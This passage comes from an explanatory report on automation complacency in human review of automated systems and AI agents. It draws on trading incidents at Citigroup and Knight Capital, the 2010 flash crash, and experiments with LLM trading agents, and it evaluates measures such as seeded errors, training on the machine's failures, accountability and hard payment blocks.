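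An agent's operator can face a similar problem with less physical danger. Suppose the bank rings the bookkeeper at ten to five to say the agent has sent eleven payments to an unknown account, which the bank can recall only before five. The bookkeeper doesn't know which invoices the agent was working on, whether it has changed the supplier file, or whether more payments are waiting. The quickest way to find out is to ask the agent, but its answer may be based on the same mistake that caused the payments, and the bookkeeper has little time to check it against anything else.

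### How well supported each effect is

The best-supported effect is that people in a hurry accept more of a machine's advice when they see it before forming their own answer. Several experiments with different tasks found this, although two of them come from overlapping teams and Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment did not confirm it. Evidence that hurry can instead strengthen people's own first answers comes mainly from Cao and colleagues.

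People deferred to automation at high rates in one staged fire and one pair of drone simulations, but none of these experiments varied the danger. In the only comparison between levels of danger, which was across the two maze experiments, people were more cautious when their simulated survival was at stake. The account of surprise relies heavily on a single accident, in which poor displays and gaps in training also played a part. A firm therefore has good reason to expect its bookkeeper to check less well when rushed, but little basis for assuming that high stakes alone will make the bookkeeper careful.

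## Unchecked errors in volatile markets

Operators in financial markets have less time to check for errors than bookkeepers do, and they lose more if they check late. A faulty order can cost a firm more with every minute, because a computer keeps carrying it out and each trade can move the price against the firm. The loss from a forged invoice, by contrast, is fixed, however late the bookkeeper finds it.

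### How a missed error grows

Suppose a program sells $100 million of shares a minute by mistake, and every $100 million sold lowers the price by 0.2%. After five minutes it has sold $500 million and the price has fallen by 1%. On average the firm has received 0.5% less than the starting price, a loss of $2.5 million. After ten minutes it has sold $1 billion at an average of 1% less, so doubling the time to detection has quadrupled the loss to $10 million.

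More generally, if the program sells *r* dollars a minute for *t* minutes, and each dollar sold lowers the price by a fraction *k*, the loss is about ½ × *k* × (*r* × *t*)<sup>2</sup>. Real prices don't fall this steadily, since other traders may buy, but the formula shows why a quick check can reduce losses more than a thorough one. A perfect check that takes ten minutes always leaves a loss of $10 million. If a cruder check after one minute catches 80% of errors, and the perfect check catches the rest, the average loss is about $2.1 million.

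Falling prices can also set off other sales. Some investors have standing instructions to sell if a price drops to a certain level, and funds that invest borrowed money may have to sell when their holdings lose value. These sales lower the price further. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes a recent example, in which hedge funds amplified swings in UK government bond yields by cutting their borrowing after conflict broke out in the Middle East. A large mistaken sale could start a similar chain of sales, although no mistake started those swings.

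### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On May 2, 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup in London set out to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's order. Two British regulators later investigated and fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, each published a *Final Notice* (2024).

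The tool the trader could have used to build the basket of shares was unavailable, so the trader typed the order straight into the order system. The system had one box for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million, the intended dollar value, into the box for units. A unit cost nearly $7,700, so the result was a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended size.

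The trader then checked the size of the order in a field that should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed had failed, and the software used −1 instead. The field showed −58,000,000, and the trader, who expected 58 million, carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft blocks, and overrode them. One soft block covered any basket worth more than $100 million. Its warning was at the bottom of the list and, because the data feed had failed, showed only a message that the system could not find the basket's value.

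Hard blocks, which the trader could not override, removed 58 of the orders. A second pop-up then asked for final confirmation and correctly showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK". An algorithm began selling at 8:56:40, in small pieces meant to be spread over the whole day.

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks in the order system stopped them | 58 | $248 billion |
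| The trading system refused them because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| They stayed open until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Within six seconds the trading system produced 284 alerts, one for each order it had accepted. Every order was above $25 million. The team that normally watched for such alerts was on leave and had handed the job to another desk eight minutes before the pop-up appeared. That desk mainly looked after clients' orders and did not escalate any of the alerts. When share prices began to fall, its staff called other trading desks within the firm and read the news to find out why. A separate risk team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The risk team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, twenty minutes after the trader had dealt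 with the problem.

The trader discovered the mistake at 9:07, while using a different system to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. That system should have shown a position of just over $1 billion that would gain if prices rose, but it showed a rapidly growing $800 million position that would gain if prices fell. The trader cancelled the order at 9:10:30, after several attempts.

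By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares in just under 14 minutes. At its average pace of roughly $100 million a minute, it would have sold about $350 million of that after the trader first saw that something was wrong. An index of European shares had fallen by just over 4% within the first five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The damage was limited because the algorithm sold slowly and had got through less than 1% of the $189 billion it had accepted.

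### Deference, bad design and a missing limit

Automation complacency and automation bias explain only part of this incident. No machine recommended the sale. The trader made the mistake, and the software was supposed to catch it. The order system and the algorithm were also conventional software that followed fixed rules, not AI agents.

The trader checked the order, but the check failed because it relied on a field that, with the price set to −1, repeated the mistyped number with a minus sign. The officers of the Royal Majesty had the same problem when they compared two positions that came from one receiver. Accepting the field's value was a form of deference, although most people would expect such a field to be either right or blank.

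The first pop-up was badly designed, because nobody could reasonably have read 711 warnings before each trade. After a smaller incident in November 2020, another trader on the same desk had said that problems with market data and price limits often triggered this pop-up. According to the PRA, the firm's auditors had reported in August of that year that nobody monitored whether traders were right to override soft blocks in this system and another. People who often see a warning, usually for harmless reasons, learn to close it, much as developers do with permission prompts.

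The trader's failure to stop at the second pop-up is harder to blame on design, because the pop-up was short and showed a total more than 3,000 times what the trader meant to sell. Reading it properly should have been enough. The trader was probably not paying attention, and having just clicked through the longer list may have made this worse.

The covering desk's failure comes closest to automation complacency, because its job that morning was to supervise an automated system. Although the monitoring system linked the alerts to a single desk and trader, the staff did not at first connect the fall in prices with an order from their own firm. But they were covering for colleagues on a holiday, and the alerts did not stop anything by themselves. The same desk had missed a linked alert in 2018, when its screen did not rank alerts by size or urgency, and that error cost Citigroup $2.7 million.

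A hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented the incident, however little attention anyone paid. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, with a ceiling of $4 billion by 2022, and Citigroup added one in London eleven days after the incident. The FCA calls this kind of limit the primary control against orders of the wrong size. A $4 billion ceiling is nearly 70 times the value of the intended trade, so it should rarely block legitimate orders.

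Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the basket's value, while people stopped none of it before selling began. The human check that finally worked used a separate system that calculated the firm's position from actual trades, so it didn't repeat the original mistake.

### An alarm that could not sound

A year earlier, Citigroup had an incident with almost no signs for its operators to notice. In January 2021 the firm switched off some risk checks that another system already performed. Because of a software bug, this also disabled a control against duplicate orders. In May a client's order caused the system to send about 600 orders a second to an exchange. The exchange noticed at 14:27, and Citigroup's staff stopped the flow by 14:45, after more than a million orders. At 600 a second, that many orders would have taken about half an hour to send.

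The monitoring teams missed the problem because the disabled control produced no alerts. This was technically an omission error, since people failed to act because no alarm sounded. But it would be unfair to call the operators complacent unless they had another way to see the orders or a duty to test the alarm. The failure came from a change made four months earlier without adequate testing.

### Limits that people loosen in a crisis

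In Citigroup's 2022 incident, one automatic control was supposed to suspend trading in a stock if its price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. The desk responsible had raised the limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the start of the COVID pandemic caused violent price swings, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident. At 15%, the control suspended only eight of the orders. The FCA found that a 5% limit would have suspended more and reduced the total sold, but would not have kept the basket out of the market.

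Raising the limit in 2020 may have been reasonable. In an invented example, the daily price changes of 300 stocks follow a bell curve. In a calm market with a standard deviation of 1.5%, a 5% limit would stop trading in one stock about every four days. In a crisis with a standard deviation of 4%, the same limit would stop trading in about 63 stocks a day, nearly all because of ordinary swings. Raising the limit to 15% would reduce that to about one stock every nineteen days. Once the market calmed down, though, a price would have to move by ten standard deviations to reach the new limit, so it would almost never stop trading. Real markets have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, but a limit set for a crisis would still be too loose for a calm market.

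Firms also have a steady incentive to loosen limits after each period of turmoil and to leave them loose. Limits that are too tight interrupt people every day, while ones that are too loose cause no trouble until an error occurs.

Traders at Citigroup could also change some limits themselves, and a hard block doesn't protect a firm if the people it restrains can easily change it. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders in another part of the business made about 985 changes to a control on the size of price quotes without the required approval. The PRA reports that 31 of these raised the maximum size and that the traders didn't know they needed approval.

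### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on August 1, 2012. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a technician missed one of eight servers when installing new trading software, and no second technician reviewed the work. The new software reused a setting that, on the missed server, activated an old function Knight had stopped using years before. That function could no longer detect when customers' orders had been filled, so it kept sending orders, turning 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

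Starting about an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the old function and described an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Whether this counts as complacency depends on whether anyone had the job of reading them. If nobody did, the firm lacked a working alarm, and more attentive employees might not have helped.

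Knight's staff made the problem worse when they intervened. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and orders sent to those servers then activated the old function too. Like the captain of Air France 447, they had to act before they understood what the system was doing. Knight had no automatic limit to stop the trading while they investigated.

### The flash crash of May 2010

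On May 6, 2010, US share indices that were already down by more than 4% fell a further 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the SEC and the US derivatives regulator, traces the fall largely to an automated program that a large investor used to sell 75,000 futures contracts (agreements to trade at a set price on a later date) worth about $4.1 billion.

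The program was set to sell 9% of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. If the market traded 20,000 contracts in a minute, the program would sell 1,800. If high-speed traders then passed contracts back and forth until the volume reached 100,000 in a minute, it would sell 9,000, even if no more investors wanted to buy than before. The program finished in about 20 minutes. The same investor had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using both manual trading and programs that accounted for price and time.

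The case gives little evidence about complacency, because the official account focuses on the program's instructions and how other automated systems reacted, rather than on a person who ignored a warning. The account is also incomplete. In 2015, US authorities charged a London trader with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he did not intend to carry out.

Later in the decline, sharp price moves caused many trading firms' systems to pause automatically so that people could assess the situation. Some firms then traded less or withdrew, which left fewer buyers, and a few shares traded for a penny. Pausing to check was sensible for each firm, but it made the market worse when many did it at once. A pause for the whole market avoids that problem. After the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds, prices there steadied and began to recover.

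### How AI agents trade in experiments

None of these incidents involved a language model. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a US Federal Reserve working paper, examines how AI agents might behave as traders. It repeats a 2009 experiment on herding, which means ignoring one's own information to follow other traders. Language models took the place of the original participants, 32 finance professionals in London.

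Each trader decided whether to buy or sell an asset that would turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. A private signal pointed to the right value 70% of the time, and traders could also see the price and earlier trades. In one version of the experiment, the price adjusted fully after each trade, while in another it adjusted slowly because the imaginary dealer who set it was unsure whether the traders had any real information.

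| | AI agents | Finance professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Followed their own signal, price adjusted fully | 61% | 46% |
| Followed their own signal, price adjusted slowly | 97% | 51% |
| Traded the same way whatever their signal | 0% to 9% | about 20% |

When the AI agents did ignore their signals, they traded against the crowd. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), another experiment from the same year, concludes that markets of language models differ too much from human ones to stand in for them. Hansen and Lee describe the AI traders in that experiment as pricing assets close to their true worth. Both results suggest that AI traders might produce fewer bubbles.

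However, the agents' independence came partly from poor reasoning. One agent had a bad signal when the price was 15.52. It reasoned that the asset still had a 30% chance of being worth 100, which made its expected value 30, so it bought. But the price was low because earlier traders had mostly sold, presumably on bad signals too. Combining that price with the agent's signal gives an expected value of only about 7. Hansen and Lee call following one's own signal "rational", but in the version with slow prices, following the crowd would have paid better in more than a third of the agents' decisions.

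After the researchers told the agents when following the crowd was profitable, the agents followed it in 47% of decisions in that version of the experiment, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A bank that tunes its agents for profit might therefore bring back the herding that untuned agents avoided. The experiment used only four models, all from 2024 and 2025, and did not try to represent a realistic market.

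### When many agents make the same mistake

In a variation of the experiment, Hansen and Lee made red the good signal and green the bad one, the reverse of the usual association. One of the four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then bought on every bad signal and sold on every good one. A newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was unaffected, so this weakness may already have disappeared. But it shows how identical agents across a whole market could make the same error without copying one another.

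Suppose 100 firms each use an agent that has a 1% chance of wrongly selling in response to a piece of news. If the agents' errors are independent, one firm will sell on average, and the chance that ten or more sell at once is less than one in ten million. If all the firms use the same model and it always reacts the same way, there is a 1% chance that all 100 sell at once. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, but only the second could cause a crash. Real firms would fall somewhere between, since they give their agents different instructions and data.

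The Bank of England's main concern about trading agents is that they might respond alike to the same triggers. Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in the speech *Agents of change* that this "could amplify volatility in stress". The Bank's *Financial Stability in Focus* paper of April 2025 had already raised the possibility of AI strategies becoming correlated. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, added that trading agents might collude or threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers.

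These are warnings about what might happen, and the evidence so far comes from simulations. In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched *Project Logos* with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project will compare simulated portfolio managers that use language models with ones that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make their decisions more alike. The BIS says the project also aims to study how agents amplify price movements under stress. It was still under way and had no results when the BIS described it.

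Correlated agents would also make human oversight harder. An operator who sees an agent selling may check whether the market is falling too. If other firms' agents are selling for the same mistaken reason, the falling price will seem to confirm the decision. Citigroup's staff had a similar problem when they searched the news to explain a fall that their own firm's orders had probably helped cause. A useful check would have to use information that the agents' trades don't affect, such as a company's accounts.

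For now, relatively few agents trade on their own. In July the Bank of England reported that trading firms mainly used more autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, coding and surveillance. The Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) draws on a survey that covered finance more widely. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 80% of the firms that completed the full survey used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set limits, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The percentages are shares of firms with any such agent and don't measure how much money the agents handle.

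The most common arrangement, in which an agent recommends and a person decides, is therefore the one where deference matters most. This arrangement may not last. Breeden considers it unrealistic to rely on a person to approve every action, and the Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* notes that recent incidents have shown how hard agents are to control, both individually and when they interact.

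### Do people follow AI advice more when prices swing?

Hansen and Lee's experiment included no investor who could accept or reject an agent's recommendation, so it can't show how volatility affects human checking. Volatility could plausibly increase or decrease it.

Time pressure is the main reason to expect investors to defer more to AI agents in volatile markets. An investor who feels pressed to act as prices fall has less time to form an independent view. In the laboratory, people short of time accepted more poor advice when they saw the machine's answer first. The pressure varies among investors, since a trader with borrowed money may have only minutes to act, while someone saving for retirement can usually ignore a bad week.

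Volatile markets may reduce complacency, mainly because forecasts fail more often and more obviously when prices swing, and people tend to lose confidence in a machine after seeing it make mistakes. In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) found across nine studies that people were less likely to use the best available algorithm when the outcome was harder to predict. Participants seemed to prefer a method with some chance of a nearly perfect answer, even if it did worse on average. Turbulent markets could therefore lead investors to return to their own judgement, which may be no better than the algorithm's.

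Volatility also makes it harder to learn whether advice is good. Suppose an AI adviser's recommendations earn an average of 0.1% per trade. If returns have a standard deviation of 1% per trade, it takes about 400 independent trades before the average gain is two standard errors above zero. If the standard deviation is 4%, it takes about 6,400. An investor in a volatile market could therefore abandon a good adviser or trust a worthless one because of one week's luck.

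An experiment could separate these effects by giving people the same good and bad recommendations in calm and volatile markets, with and without a deadline, and counting how many bad ones they accept. The incidents can't separate them, because Citigroup's trader made the mistake on a quiet holiday morning and volatility contributed mainly through a limit that the firm had loosened two years before. The evidence that people check less in volatile markets is therefore indirect, and comes from a few such incidents and from laboratory studies of time pressure in other fields. The evidence that a missed error costs more in a market is much stronger, because Citigroup and Knight both lost millions of dollars a minute while their staff were still looking for the cause.

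## Which measures make people catch more errors

Citigroup's limit on the size of a basket protects the bank without making traders more attentive. Most other remedies try to change what the operator does. Some target attention, and others target deference, incentives or workload. A measure that works on one may have no effect on the others.

### Giving the task back for a while

People who monitor gauges by hand catch most faults, so one way to restore attention is to switch the automation off occasionally. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this with the same kind of flight simulation as the 1993 gauge experiment. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of US Navy research papers, gives detection rates from an early account of the work.

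Eighteen people with no pilot training steered and managed fuel for three half-hour sessions while a computer monitored the engine gauges. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the gauges for ten minutes before the computer resumed. In a second group, only people who had been catching too few of the computer's failures did this. In the third group, the computer monitored the gauges throughout.

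All three groups caught about 35% of the computer's failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, the first two groups caught about 62% and the third roughly 30%. Experienced pilots also improved, though they started from a higher level. The benefit faded over the following blocks, but a later study found that a second period of manual work could help sustain it.

Switching too often may hurt performance. In another experiment in Morrison's collection, people could hand the steering to a fully reliable autopilot for two minutes at a time, and those who switched more often performed worse. The data were preliminary, and people who were already struggling may have switched more.

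The manual period also has a drawback, because the computer stops catching faults. Suppose the computer catches 87.5% of faults and the operator catches 30% of the rest, so that together they miss about 9%. If the operator works alone for ten minutes and catches 75%, they miss 25%. If they then catch 62% of the faults the computer misses over the next 40 minutes, the two together miss about 5%. The average over the full 50 minutes is still about 9%, so the better monitoring only offsets the extra misses in the manual period. A manual period would reduce total misses with a less reliable computer, but could easily increase them with an agent that gets 99.5% of payments right.

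A firm can avoid this loss by letting the agent do the same work in parallel. The bookkeeper might match four of the month's forty invoices by hand, without seeing the agent's version, and then compare the two. This takes the time needed to match four invoices, but it gives the bookkeeper some practice at a skill that would otherwise fade. It is uncertain whether it would also make the bookkeeper check the other thirty-six more carefully, since the evidence comes from people watching gauges for an hour and a half.

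### Planting errors on purpose

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe how many airports make threats less rare for screeners by using threat image projection. This software adds a prerecorded picture of a threat to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, and a message on the screen tells the screener if they miss it. The airport can then calculate a detection rate, which it can hardly ever do with real weapons and bombs because they are so rare. The idea is older than airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales trace its basic principles to the psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspection.

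Seeding probably improves detection as well as measuring it. It makes targets more common, and people miss a smaller share of common targets, as the radiologists did when half of their images showed cancer. Telling screeners that they missed a bomb also reminds them that some images are dangerous. In the laboratory studies where feedback made people less willing to report rare targets, it kept confirming that nearly every image was harmless.

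But an airport cannot tell from its own figures how much seeding helps. If every screener sees projected threats, the airport cannot compare them with screeners who do not. It also cannot count the real threats that everyone missed. Some projected images look artificial, and screeners find a threat more easily when it does not match the rest of the bag, so a high score on projected threats may overstate how well they would find real ones.

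Seeding probably also causes more false alarms, because rarity mainly affects how much evidence people want before they report a target. In a standard model of detection, a reviewer who becomes readier to report errors but no better at recognising them could go from catching 50% of errors to catching 69%, while false alarms rise from 2.3% to 6.7% of sound invoices. In 1,000 invoices with five real errors, the reviewer would catch about one more error and hold up about 44 more sound invoices. If an error costs $5,000 and a wrongly held payment costs $50, the firm saves about $4,800 and spends about $2,200, plus the time needed to prepare and remove the seeds.

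A small firm would also struggle to measure one person's detection rate. If it plants errors in two invoices a month and the bookkeeper catches 60% of them, the 24 seeded invoices in a year give a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Pooling 240 seeded invoices across ten bookkeepers would reduce the margin to about six points for the group. The firm could then judge its review process reasonably well, but it would have little basis for ranking individual bookkeepers.

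Software can safely plant errors in an agent's work. In a permission prompt, it can alter just the wording, as in Anthropic's experiment. That experiment measured whether people caught the planted errors, but didn't test whether planting errors repeatedly would help people catch more. In finished work, the firm must keep any payment with a planted error from reaching the bank if the reviewer misses it.

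### Training that includes the machine's failures

Letting people experience failures before they start work also makes failures less unexpected. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with 24 engineering students, and later excluded one for not following the procedure. The students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could open the underlying readings, but each reading disappeared after ten seconds.

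The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. Half the students also saw it fail during training, when it raised no alarm for two of the ten faults. For the other half, it worked perfectly during training. In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one.

| | Trained with missed alarms | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 19.1 | 14.4 |
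| Omission errors at the first missed alarm | 18% | 80% |
| Omission errors at the second missed alarm | 18% | 22% |

The training had a large effect on the first failure, but trained students also checked about a third more while nothing seemed wrong. The students who had only received a warning caught up after one failure, and the effect lasted while the aid handled two more faults correctly before missing another. That is longer than the effect of a visible failure lasted in people reviewing an agent's code, where it may have faded after a single correct task. Both comparisons involve very few people. The 18% in the table is two students out of eleven.

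For the last fault, the aid raised an alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis. About 74% of the students followed it, and the training made no difference. Both groups had opened only about 60% of the readings they needed to verify earlier diagnoses. Students who experienced missed alarms in training had learned to look at the system when the aid was silent, but not to doubt its diagnoses. In an earlier experiment by the same research group, people who received wrong diagnoses during training checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look at the system more while the aid was silent.

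Most of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had not opened all the necessary readings, but a fifth had. Telling that fifth to look more often would probably not have helped.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This conclusion fits the results for wrong diagnoses better than those for missed alarms, where training prevented most of the first omission errors. Training for agent operators should therefore include each kind of failure they may face: a forged invoice that the agent doesn't flag, a genuine invoice that it calls a duplicate, and a finished table that contains a wrong payment.

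The closest evidence on AI agents comes from the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. People fixed more silent defects after seeing their earlier results, though practice may also have helped.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

Training can make people expect errors, but the machine's answer may still influence them once they see it. A firm can delay showing them the answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to do this with 199 people, who had to replace an ingredient in meals to lower the carbohydrates. Some participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, some had to wait for the AI's answer, and some had to click to see it.

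Participants who used these designs followed the AI's wrong suggestions less often than participants who saw a suggestion and an explanation immediately. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't, so the reviewers who most need help may benefit least.

In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment with alien puzzles, answering before seeing the AI's advice reduced how often people matched poor advice by 5 percentage points without a timer and by 15 with one. This suggests that the benefit is modest when people have plenty of time and larger when they are in a hurry. People can still be persuaded after they commit to an answer, however, as Jones and colleagues found when students talked to an AI after answering.

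In these trials, people had to choose one answer to a short question. An operator who works out a full answer to every task saves no time by using the agent. A more practical version would ask for only the most important part of the answer. For example, before showing the invoice's account number, the software could ask the bookkeeper to enter the last four digits from the supplier file. Someone who has just typed 4471 is likely to notice that the number on the invoice ends in 9026, and the software can also compare the two.

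### Explanations that make a check cheaper

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) proposes that the effect of an AI's explanations on overreliance depends on how much effort they save people. In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the mazes were difficult, where checking a highlighted route is much easier than finding one. They made little difference on easy mazes because people could already check the answer easily.

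Such an explanation lowers *c*, the effort a check takes, in the rule for when a check is worth making. It should help only if it reveals the error. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) found in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for the Financial Conduct Authority, that some explanations can make errors harder to detect.

In one study, 8,860 UK adults imagined applying for credit and accepted or challenged an algorithm's decision on each of five applications. They knew that the algorithm could make mistakes, and they earned money for correct answers. Three of the five decisions were wrong. In one, the algorithm used false data, a debt collection that did not appear in the applicant's profile. In another, it rejected someone with an income of £180,000 because of debt collections alone. In the third, it ignored an income of £280,000.

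The first group saw all the data available to the algorithm, including data it had not used, along with the average for past applicants. The second saw only the factors the algorithm had used and how important each was. The third saw those factors with the averages and the source of each figure, and the fourth also saw the exact decision rule. The table gives the first group's results and how much each other group's results differed from them, in percentage points.

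| | List of all data | Factors used | Factors with averages and sources | The same, plus the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the decision based on false data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged the decision based on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged the decision that ignored income | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Felt confident about challenging decisions | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

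People could easily find the false data with any of the explanations, because they could compare two entries that should have matched. The other two errors were in the algorithm's reasoning, and nothing on the screen contradicted it. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw how the algorithm reasoned may have checked whether it had followed its rule instead of whether the rule was sensible. They also suggest that extra information could have made the errors less noticeable.

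Differences between the lists may explain part of the result. The first group saw how the applicant compared with past applicants on every item, while the other groups saw only the factors the algorithm had used. Leaving an income of £280,000 off the list gives people less reason to ask why the algorithm ignored it, even though the income still appeared in the applicant's profile. Every group received some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether an explanation is better than none.

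Another problem with the two errors of reasoning is that the researchers counted a rejection as wrong if their own simplified model predicted that the applicant would keep up with payments. A participant who thought debt collections justified refusing credit was not being careless. People could establish for certain that the algorithm had made a mistake only in the case with false data.

The maze and credit experiments are compatible if explanations help people catch errors only when they make it easier to compare the answer with something independent of it. Suppose an agent pays a forged invoice and explains that the account number matches the invoice. That explanation is true and would reassure the bookkeeper, but showing the new number beside the one from last month's payment would expose the problem in seconds. A firm also can't choose between these displays by asking people which they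 prefer, because the credit applicants became more confident as they became less accurate.

### Making people answer for the result

A better display does little if the operator faces too few consequences for errors to bother using it. Accountability, which means expecting to have to justify one's decisions to someone, is supposed to give the operator a reason to use it.

In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested the effect of accountability on students using a flight simulator with an imperfect automated aid. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. This suggests that what people are accountable for matters. For example, a bookkeeper whose manager asks only how quickly payments go out has a reason to hurry through them.

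*When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports six experiments on AI-generated office work with 1,370 people. In one, participants imagined working for a marketing agency and reviewed four social media posts for a clothes shop. Two contained errors, such as a claim that the shop was open around the clock. Some participants read that they had to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. Others read that a basic check was enough and that no manager would review the posts.

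People who felt less accountable rated themselves as more complacent, and more complacent people were more likely to accept the false posts but not significantly more likely to accept the accurate ones. There is therefore no sign that the less complacent participants simply rejected everything. An experiment with 160 retail workers who reviewed a summary of customer feedback found the same pattern.

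The estimated effect is fairly small. The instructions in the social media experiment raised people's sense of accountability by 0.44 points, from 5.63 to 6.07. Le and Kunz's estimates imply that a drop of that size, acting through complacency, would raise a 50% chance of accepting the post about opening hours to about 52%. In an experiment about a car dealership's email, the instructions changed people's sense of accountability by 2.76 points, and a drop of that size would raise a 50% chance of acceptance to about 57%. These calculations assume that feeling less accountable causes complacency. But the analysis used people's own ratings, so some of the link may exist because conscientious people both felt more accountable and checked more.

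In the dealership experiment, accountability was related to complacency but not to how much people relied on the AI's supposed expertise. If that is right, accountability might make the bookkeeper open the invoice, but it might help less if the bookkeeper has already opened it and trusts the agent's judgement.

Shared work appears to weaken people's willingness to check. In an experiment on scheduling clinic appointments, complacent participants were less willing to oversee the AI's output if their work was closely tied to a team's. Complacency made no significant difference among participants who worked independently. This fits Skitka's finding that pairs in a simulator caught no more of an automated aid's errors than individuals. A firm that wants two people to approve each payment should probably give them different things to check, such as the account number and the delivery note, and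 record who checked which.

Le and Kunz also compared accountability for outcomes with accountability for following procedures. In a task about a television warranty, more complacent people had a stronger tendency to accept wrong AI output if their employer would judge them on procedure, but not if it would judge them on results. They recommend emphasising results, since people can follow every step of a procedure without asking whether the answer is right. But accountability for results did not significantly lower the tendency to accept wrong output among people with average complacency. It could also be unfair, because a careful bookkeeper might be blamed for missing a forgery that nobody would have recognised.

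### Fewer decisions, and limits that need no attention

People try harder when they are held accountable, and a lighter workload makes that effort easier. In another of Le and Kunz's experiments, about a customer's refund, low accountability was clearly linked to complacency only when the task was complicated and participants had other urgent work. This is consistent with the gauge experiments, in which competing tasks made people miss failures.

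Reducing the number of decisions isn't enough by itself. In Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant, people who saw ten prompts blocked no more of the unwanted actions than people who saw eighteen. The checkpoints that Zhou and colleagues added to an agent's work saved time, but their trial didn't test whether people caught more errors. It also matters what operators do with the time, since a bookkeeper who gets fewer prompts but must answer them during phone calls may still miss errors.

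One measure is to limit how long people review without a break. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the EU allows screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, but researchers know little about how performance changes over that time, so the limit's benefit is uncertain. The limit also makes staffing harder, because many airports would find longer shifts more practical.

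A firm can catch more errors with fewer checks if it chooses what to check by risk. In the earlier example, one payment in fifty goes to a new account, and these payments contain half of all errors. A bookkeeper who checks every payment with a detection rate of 13.6% catches 13.6% of the errors. One who checks only payments to new accounts, and catches 60% of the errors there, catches 30% of all errors with a fiftieth of the checks. Checking only these payments catches more errors overall as long as the detection rate on them exceeds 27.2%. An automated classifier can check the remaining payments, and the firm can sample a few of them by hand in case it has misjudged where the risk lies.

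For the most serious errors, a hard block can replace the warning. The payment software could block any transfer to a new account number until someone has telephoned the supplier and entered the name of the person who confirmed it. At forty invoices a month, with one in fifty going to a new account, this would require about ten calls a year. The software applies the rule even when the bookkeeper is tired or the agent's explanation sounds convincing.

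The Citigroup case shows that hard blocks can stop errors after people have clicked past the warnings, but a single incident can't show how often they delay legitimate work. Hard blocks also protect only against errors that someone has foreseen, and people can still defeat them while following the procedure. If the bookkeeper calls the phone number on the forged invoice, the fraudster will answer and confirm the account. The software should therefore take the number from the supplier file, which the agent must not be able to change.

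## Laws and rules that depend on a human reviewer

Some laws require firms to have a person check an automated system. Most of these laws specify who the reviewer should be and what the reviewer must be able to do, but not how many of the system's errors the reviewer must catch.

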